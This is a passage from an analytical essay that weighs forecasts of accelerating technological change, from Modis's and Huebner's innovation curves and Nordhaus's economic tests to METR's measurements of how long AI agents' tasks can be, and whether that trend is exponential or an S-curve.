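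| 2012 | Mid-1990s | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| 2023 | Before AI | About 2052 |
| 2025 | Between the internet and AI | 2050–2052, then 2085–2092 |
| 2026 | Around the time of AI | About 2050 |

The dates moved by about five years between 2002 and 2012 because Modis began counting from 1995 instead of 2000. The larger revision followed the success of AI chatbots. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), he declared AI the next milestone and expected it to add somewhat less complexity than the internet had. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he expected it to add slightly more than the internet had.

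A milestone in 2023 came ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and about fifteen years later than the exponential had, so the S-curve did better on this test. However, the S-curve's estimated peak moved 25 years later over 23 years of research. The 2025 fits put it about seven-tenths of the way from the internet to AI, or about 2015 when converted to calendar time as before. In Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic, the estimated peak also moved later before the real turning point.

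The 2025 and 2026 papers use a shorter list of 14 milestones, starting with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. Modis asked more than a hundred Nobel laureates for suggestions, kept three of the old lists, and added one he got from ChatGPT and edited. The last six milestones, with dates from *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), largely determine the result.

| Milestone | Year | Years until the next |
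|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aircraft | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 27 (forecast) |

None of the measured gaps is longer than the one before it, so by Modis's own measure the pace of change has never fallen. The decline appears only where the curve extends beyond the data. There is some evidence in the data that the acceleration is slowing. From the control of fire to the Renaissance, each gap was on average about 2.5 times shorter than the last, and since then about 1.8 times shorter. But much of that difference comes from the two equal gaps of 46 years, and moving a single date would change it.

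In 2012 Modis raised the objection that the acceleration might be an illusion of memory. He answered it in 2025, arguing that nobody is likely to have forgotten a major milestone since the Renaissance. This addresses old events that are missing from the list, but not recent ones that may not belong there. For example, few people can yet judge whether social media will rank with the printing press in five hundred years.

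Modis adds a physical reason to expect a decline in these papers. Cream on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are complicated. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, rises throughout the mixing, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy increases, so if entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve. He admits that this relationship is not rigorous in every case. A cup of coffee is also close to an isolated system, whereas human society receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. The analogy explains why complexity might eventually fall, but it cannot be used to predict when.

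Modis points to population growth to explain the timing of the peak in complexity. His S-curve for population grows fastest in 1997, about 25 years before that peak, and a newborn takes roughly that long to grow up and start contributing. If fewer additional people mean fewer new ideas a generation later, innovation should now be slowing. The match is suggestive, but he found it after fitting both curves, and both peaks depend on the fits.

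Modis cannot yet calculate how much change AI brings, because his formula requires the date of the next milestone. If a milestone of equal importance arrives well before 2050, the value for AI will rise above his curve, and the peak will have to move again.

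## Huebner's bell curve of innovation

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, put the peak of innovation in 1873, whereas Modis placed the fastest change near the end of the twentieth century. In *Entering a dark age of innovation*, Huebner told Adler (2005) that advances kept arriving later than predicted, which made him wonder whether technology has a limit.

Huebner meant an economic limit, which he expected technology to reach before any physical one. For example, he noted that people could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would not be worth the cost.

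### Counting innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) used a published list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology, compiled by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. For the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, he divided the number in each year by the world population. He reasoned that this rate should follow a bell curve if technology had a limit, but grow exponentially if it didn't, because people would have more and more technology to build on.

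The rate was highest around 1845 and fell throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. Huebner then fitted a bell curve, adjusted so that a larger population makes the peak higher and narrower:

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of innovations per year per billion people, P is the world population in billions and t is the year. Multiplying r by P gives the total number of innovations in a year.

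| Year | Population (billions) | Innovations per billion people | Total innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 23 |

Even on Huebner's own curve, the total kept rising until about 1980, a century after the rate per head had peaked.

Huebner added up the yearly totals of innovations, past and future, and called the sum the economic limit of technology. By this measure, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. The remaining 15% amounts to roughly 1,300 more innovations of the kind on the list.

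He also forecast that in 2024 the rate would fall below three per billion people, the highest level of the Dark Ages. He told Adler that he was not predicting a new dark age, since a much larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people did. Nobody can properly check the forecasts for 2018 and 2024, because there is no later count by the same standard and no independent measure of how close technology is to its limit.

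Huebner's other measure, patents granted to US residents divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), patents per head had halved by 1985 but were back to 75% of the peak by 1999. In 2019, US residents received about 167,000 patents, or roughly 510 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 per million in 1916. The patent data therefore no longer follow the bell curve that Huebner saw.

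The number of patents depends on the law as well as on inventiveness, so this recovery does not show that Americans have become more inventive. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent law changed a lot over the period. In 1982, for example, Congress created a specialised appeals court that proved friendlier to patent holders, and courts later allowed more patents on software. For the same reason, the earlier decline is weaker evidence that invention was slowing.

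### Objections to the count

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing. He said only some of these had improved exponentially.

Other lists give Huebner some support. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Woodley found in 2012 that Huebner's numbers correlated at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Murray also found that science was most productive per head in the late nineteenth century. *Scientific stagnation* explains that he covered only the period before 1950 and used only reference works written after that date, to reduce the bias towards recent events. Huebner's peak is therefore unlikely to be just the result of relying on one book.

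A much larger list gives a different result, at least for the United States, the leading country. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to collect 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, ending in 1999. Innovations per head stagnated in Britain and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War, but in the United States they rose steadily for more than two centuries. Wikipedia may cover modern inventions more fully than old ones, which could explain part of the American rise. Either way, the date of a peak depends on the list and country a researcher chooses.

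Innovations from the most recent years are the hardest to count. Buera and colleagues stopped at 1999 because later innovations might not yet be fully recorded, whereas Huebner's data run to 2003. Huebner thought his list, if anything, overcounted innovations from recent decades, since it includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions.

John Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's findings but not his conclusion. Smart, who expected a Singularity between 2040 and 2080, told Adler that innovation was becoming less visible as it moved into machines. A modern car, for example, requires enormous computation in its design, supply chain and manufacture, which people no longer notice as innovation. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology do not notice a development, it is probably minor.

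Smart's explanation could account for a decline in any list, so it is hard to test with lists. But hidden innovation should still make products better or cheaper, so some of it should appear in productivity statistics.

Smart also reviewed the paper. A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), summarises another of the paper's explanations, that people become less interested in developing more technology as it satisfies their needs. One reader replied that people would invent new needs.

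### The wrong denominator

Huebner divided the number of innovations by the whole world population, although most people have never had the education or money to develop new technology. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) argued that the people who produce innovations are a declining share of humanity. Buera and colleagues found that one or two countries, with less than 10% of the world's people, produced half of all innovations over the last three centuries.

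To see why this matters, suppose that only some countries innovate, and that the population of the others grows faster.

| | Start | A century later |
|---|---|---|
| People in innovating countries | 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion |
| People elsewhere | 1.2 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Innovations per year | 20 | 40 |
| Innovations per billion people in innovating countries | 50 | 50 |
| Innovations per billion people worldwide | 12.5 | 6.7 |

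Total innovation doubles and nobody becomes less inventive, yet Huebner's rate per head falls by almost half. A falling rate therefore does not by itself show that technology is approaching a limit.

However, the decline may look worse with a better denominator than population. Huebner pointed out that US education spending per head grew about sixfold in the second half of the twentieth century, while the population nearly doubled. The number of researchers has grown even faster. *Scientific stagnation* quotes a calculation by the economist Benjamin Jones that the number of knowledge-producing workers in the United States rose about 19-fold between 1900 and 2000, while productivity rose about sixfold. Each worker therefore added only about a third as much to productivity as in 1900.

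This is evidence that innovations have become more expensive, which is different from innovation having peaked. If research spending grows fast enough, the number of innovations can keep rising even though each one costs more. Predicting that growth will stop requires a further assumption about how much research people will be able and willing to pay for.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoided counting innovations. They compared research effort with the growth it produced, using the identity

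growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the density of a chip, as Moore's law describes, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in this area has halved about every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They found similar declines in farming and medicine.

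Drugs are an extreme example. According to a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, quoted in *Scientific stagnation*, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. But the causes they suggested included cautious regulators and competition from good existing drugs, so the rising cost does not only reflect how hard new drugs are to discover.

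New ideas may also take more effort because researchers have more to learn, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. He estimated that great innovators typically began active research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end. The cause matters for Singularity forecasts because an AI system already trained on the scientific literature might escape this burden, but would still face a shortage of good ideas if people had found most of them. Huebner allowed that his data might show a limit of the human brain rather than of technology, and named AI among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again.

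Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions how Bloom and colleagues measure progress. They treat every doubling as equal, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. The later doubling adds a million times as many transistors, or about 55,000 times as many per researcher, since the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Both measures are valid, but percentage growth is the right one for testing a Singularity forecast, which assumes exponential growth or faster. The 18-fold rise shows that the exponential growth of Moore's law depended on a growing supply of researchers.

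### What happens if research stops growing

Economists often describe ideas that become harder to find with the formula

g = αS / A^β

where g is the growth rate of technology, A is its current level, S is the amount of research and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3 for the US economy.

With β = 3, research has to grow by 6% a year, doubling about every 12 years, to keep technology growing at 2%. If research stays constant instead, growth falls from 2% to 0.5% after fifty years and 0.3% after a hundred. Technology is then 1.9 times as advanced as at the start, compared with 7.4 times under steady growth. It never reaches a ceiling, but it does not come close to a Singularity either. (Diminishing returns matter in the same way for AI systems that do AI research.)

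The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, expects growth to slow down substantially for this reason. In a passage that the blog Cold Takes quotes, he attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per head to population growth. Most of the rest came from better education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people doing research. None of these can increase forever. The share of people in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Jones expects the slowdown "unless something dramatic changes", and AI that can do research would be such a change.

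### The dispute over disruptive research

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked at how later researchers used earlier work. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and scored each one by

(a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, while a score near −1 means they used it together with the work it built on.

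The average disruption score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* described this as a drop in innovation of at least 90%, but Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly constant. The average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew.

Even the fall in the average may be largely an error in the data. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that many older papers have high scores only because their references are missing from the database. If a paper has no recorded references, b and c are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. If a tenth of one year's papers lack recorded references and the rest average 0.02, the average for that year is about 0.12, six times too high. As records improve, the average falls even if research does not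 change.

When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they exclude such papers or adjust for them. Papers also now have longer reference lists, which makes the score harder to interpret because later authors have more chances to cite one of the references too. The figure of 90% is therefore unreliable, and researchers still disagree about whether a smaller decline is real. Bloom and colleagues did not use these scores, so the case that ideas are harder to find does not depend on them.

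### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, the economist who criticised World3, looked for signs of acceleration in the economy itself. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20% a year.

Nordhaus argued that rapid progress in computing does not by itself make the whole economy grow faster. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a larger share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, and the fast-growing part of the economy comes to dominate. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and growth eventually depends on the sectors that improve most slowly, such as handicrafts in Nordhaus's example.

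In one simulation, he held the number of workers constant, let the productivity of capital rise by 10% a year and set the elasticity between capital and labour at 1.25. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Evidence that innovation is not speeding up therefore cannot rule out an economic singularity.

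Nordhaus derived seven tests from his models and applied them to US data up to about 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards fast-improving industries | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
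| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

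(Productivity here means output relative to all inputs, including capital.)

Even the two positive results pointed to a distant date. In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%. At its recent pace of increase, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Nordhaus added that housing or measurement problems might explain much of the rise in capital's share. Information's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach the same level.

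These dates are based on the assumptions that old trends continue and that machines replace labour no more easily than before. Those assumptions were reasonable for the computers of 2014, which could replace clerks who added up columns of figures but not the people who wrote the software. AI that can do a much wider range of jobs would raise the elasticity of substitution, and economists could not have predicted this from decades of earlier data. The tests are more useful when economists repeat them, and Nordhaus hoped they would be used to track the evidence over time.

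The United States has done somewhat better on the productivity test since Nordhaus wrote. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and by about 2% a year in the first half of the 2020s. The newer rate is close to the average since the late 1940s, so it is a recovery rather than an unprecedented acceleration. These figures are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, because output per hour also rises when companies give workers more equipment. Heavy investment in data centres may account for some of the growth.

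Slow productivity growth now is only weak evidence about the 2030s. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings and methods around the motors.

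## AI task lengths: exponential or S-curve?

Researchers can test an AI model within weeks of its release, whereas productivity statistics can take decades to reflect a new technology. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has used such tests to produce the best-known chart of AI progress. The chart shows the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people. This length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Critics reply, as Modis did to Kurzweil, that the exponential is only the early part of an S-curve.

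### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from a few seconds to a working day or more. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

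AI agents, which are language models equipped with software tools, then attempt the same tasks several times each. They succeed less often as the tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%.

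Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A curve through those two points gives an 89% chance of success on an 8-minute task and 18% on a 4-hour task.

This curve is logistic, like the S-curves in forecasts, but its horizontal axis shows task length instead of time, so it can't be used to tell whether AI progress will slow. To study progress, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The dispute is about whether this trend will bend.

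METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would be faster.

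### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A month of work is about 167 hours, so a one-hour horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach it, which would take a little over four years at that rate.

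In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

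(The revised figure since 2019 uses the original estimates for models older than GPT-4.)

Part of the steepening came from the new tasks. They lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models had not changed. But growth was also faster after 2023 on the original tasks.

METR soon began to run out of difficult tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

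A new version, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the news site The Information put the doubling time at 3.6 months and reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

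A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth per year. It lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so growth has stayed fast but has not clearly accelerated further. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives feedback, took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. The 3.6-month figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

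### How reliable the human times are

METR has no usable measurements of how long people take to complete many of its tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks. The share is much higher for long tasks, where METR had timed people on only 5 of 31. According to Faisal, most of the completion times in the November version are estimates.

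These errors affect the horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the line on METR's chart moves up or down but its slope stays the same.

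An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks estimated at 40 hours really take 20. The measured growth from 1 hour to 40 would then be actual growth from 1 hour to 20, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.4 months. The trend would still be fast and exponential. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

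Nguyen and Fithian question the use of human time as the scale. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

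This could account for some of the acceleration in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later, so the leading models crossed most of the flat region in that time. The flat region cannot explain the growth since then, from one hour to many. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the horizons.

### An S-curve that turned in June 2025

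In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fit METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had considered an S-curve in its original paper but found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

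They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and measured horizons. Its square root is a typical prediction error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
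| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which treats equal percentage errors alike. The S-curve appears to fit more than twelve times as well, but that comparison measures errors in minutes, which favours the curve fitted that way.

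Measuring errors in minutes also makes the fit depend almost entirely on the newest models. The longest horizon in the data was 173 minutes, and missing it by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting a tenth of GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon adds only about 24. A curve can therefore get several years of early progress badly wrong and still score well.

The last row of the table is further evidence that the scores reflect the fitting method. The model with two exponentials has eight times the error of METR's single exponential, even though it can reproduce that curve almost exactly by setting the second exponential's contribution close to zero. If both had been fitted to minimise the same error, the more flexible model could hardly have done worse. Ge and colleagues instead fitted it to the success or failure of individual tasks. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison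 unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

### What a product of S-curves implies

Ge and colleagues also proposed a cause. In their account, models first improved because companies made them larger and trained them on more data. Those gains were levelling off when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the first of the reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The horizon in this account is

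h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂R)

where B is the ability of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow an S-curve, and R counts only for reasoning models. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for B and 6 June 2026 for R. Without another breakthrough of similar size, growth would then level off.

A theorem in the paper covers a simpler case, in which k S-curves multiply together. Each has a ceiling of 1, and their inflection points are a distance α apart, with α at least 2:

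f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Long before its inflection point, each factor grows like eˣ, so the product grows like e^(kx). After its inflection point a factor is close to 1 and contributes almost no further growth. Between the first inflection point and the last, the product is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and after the last one it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

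The formula implies that the percentage growth rate is about k − x/α, which is roughly the number of factors still growing. With four factors, the growth rate falls to three-quarters, a half and then a quarter of its starting value as the first three factors pass their inflection points, so the doubling time becomes 1.3, 2 and then 4 times its starting length. In this model, doubling times never get shorter, and they lengthen well before the plateau.

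In METR's data, growth sped up instead, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to about four, so the theorem cannot explain the trend. The base-and-reasoning model can explain it because the 1 in its formula lets reasoning add almost nothing at first and then speed up growth as it improves. In the theorem, all the technologies grow at full speed from the beginning. The proof is therefore for a different model from the one that fits the history. In the model that fits, a new technology can restart growth at any time.

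### How the forecasts did in 2026

METR originally estimated task lengths of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the single S-curve must have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June. Its ceiling was twice that, between three and four hours.

The first evidence against that ceiling appeared before the paper was published. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025. The confidence interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, was too wide to show whether the model had exceeded the ceiling. Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was much clearer evidence. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would still leave it below six hours.

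The table compares forecasts for late 2026. The three exponential rows start from the revised estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and project it one year ahead.

| Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3–4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Cotra's median forecast, January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | About 90 hours |
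| Reported in November 2026 | About a working week, or 40 hours |

The human times in the November version are so uncertain that the true value could plausibly be 20 or 80 hours. The data therefore cannot show which exponential was best, but the S-curve was about ten times too low.

The base-and-reasoning model did better, but only briefly. Its forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. The forecast was too low even before it flattened. Starting from 173 minutes and doubling every seven months gives about six hours by that date, half of what Opus 4.6 had already reached in February.

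Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that existing forecasts were fragile. That point still holds, because the exponential forecast with a seven-month doubling time was also too low, but their claim that the data did not support exponential growth now looks weak. Their fitted inflection point fell close to the present, as in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic.

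Cotra, who now works at METR, made a wide forecast in January, with 15 hours at her 20th percentile and 40 hours at her 80th. By early March she considered it much too conservative. She also expected her colleagues to have trouble through the end of the year making tasks long enough to measure the best models.

### Four trends that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, treats METR's tasks like questions in an exam. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes a human, plus a random amount because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. The author tried four curves for the growth of ability over time, and all four fitted the revised data about equally well.

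| Trend in ability | Growth in the horizon | Month-long tasks at 50% success | 125-year tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
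| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

(The brackets give 95% ranges. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of when AI could automate coding.)

The author also tried fitting a finite-time singularity, in which growth becomes infinite at a particular date, to METR's measurements. The Bayesian analysis began with a range of plausible dates, which the data barely changed. The measurements therefore provide no useful evidence for or against such a singularity.

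The more recent figures support the faster trends. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and continues to double every 3.6 months, models will reach month-long tasks around mid-2027, before the start of the linear trend's range. However, the November tasks differ from those in the reanalysis, so this is only weak evidence.

METR argues that an S-curve fits poorly because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second argument is correct, but it undermines the first, because an S-curve with a distant ceiling would fit almost as well as an exponential. The data can still rule out a nearby ceiling, as they did in 2026.

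A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis left out AI models from before 2023, which the other curve shapes might not fit. The author added them and again found only small differences in fit, although the older models produced a visible bend that no smooth curve captured well.

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long because METR ignored differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length. For Opus 4.5, it gave an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. The METR researcher replied that the original method already accounts for these differences because it is fitted to results from both easy and hard tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for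 real differences in difficulty. He recalled hearing that only about 60% of such estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured times. The author conceded part of the argument, and the tenfold correction now looks doubtful.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects to forecasters who assume that it will do so now. Forecasts of solar power, for example, repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. For people who do not trust any model of AI progress, he recommends Lindy's law as a default. Under this law, a process of unknown cause will on average last about as long again as it already has. AI had been improving rapidly since 2019, so he expected this to continue for about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it would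 last less than two more.

The calculation assumes that people are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend's age is s and its total duration is T, then s/T is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that T exceeds some longer time t is s/t. With s = 7 years, the chance that the trend lasts more than nine years in total is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The chance that it lasts more than 14 years is 50%, so the median remaining duration is seven years.

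But the mean of this distribution is infinite, because very long durations are fairly likely. If "on average" refers to the mean, and the mean remaining time is seven years, the chance of lasting past nine years becomes (7/9)², or 60%, and the chance of ending within two years rises to 40%.

The result also depends on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
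|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began winning image contests | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when METR's horizons began growing faster | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander describes the rule as a guide to when a trend will change shape. METR's trend changed shape in about 2024, when it became steeper, and this is a good reason to use the last row. The rule does not predict the direction of the next change.

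People rarely look at a trend at a random moment. They notice it once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. By 1960, world population growth had been speeding up for about two thousand years, so Lindy's law would have given a chance of about 0.5% that the acceleration would end within ten years, yet it ended in that decade. One case chosen because the rule failed does not refute the rule, and the yearly doubling of chip components did last longer after 1965 than it had before.

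Alexander prefers to understand the process behind a trend and recommends the rule only when that understanding is missing. The rule works well as a reply to someone who predicts an immediate plateau without giving a cause. It is much weaker as a forecast of AI, because people know something about the causes of the trend, such as how fast companies are building data centres.

### Judgement and everyday work

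METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check. The November version also includes work that depends on judgement, and the models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to tell yet whether this progress is exponential.

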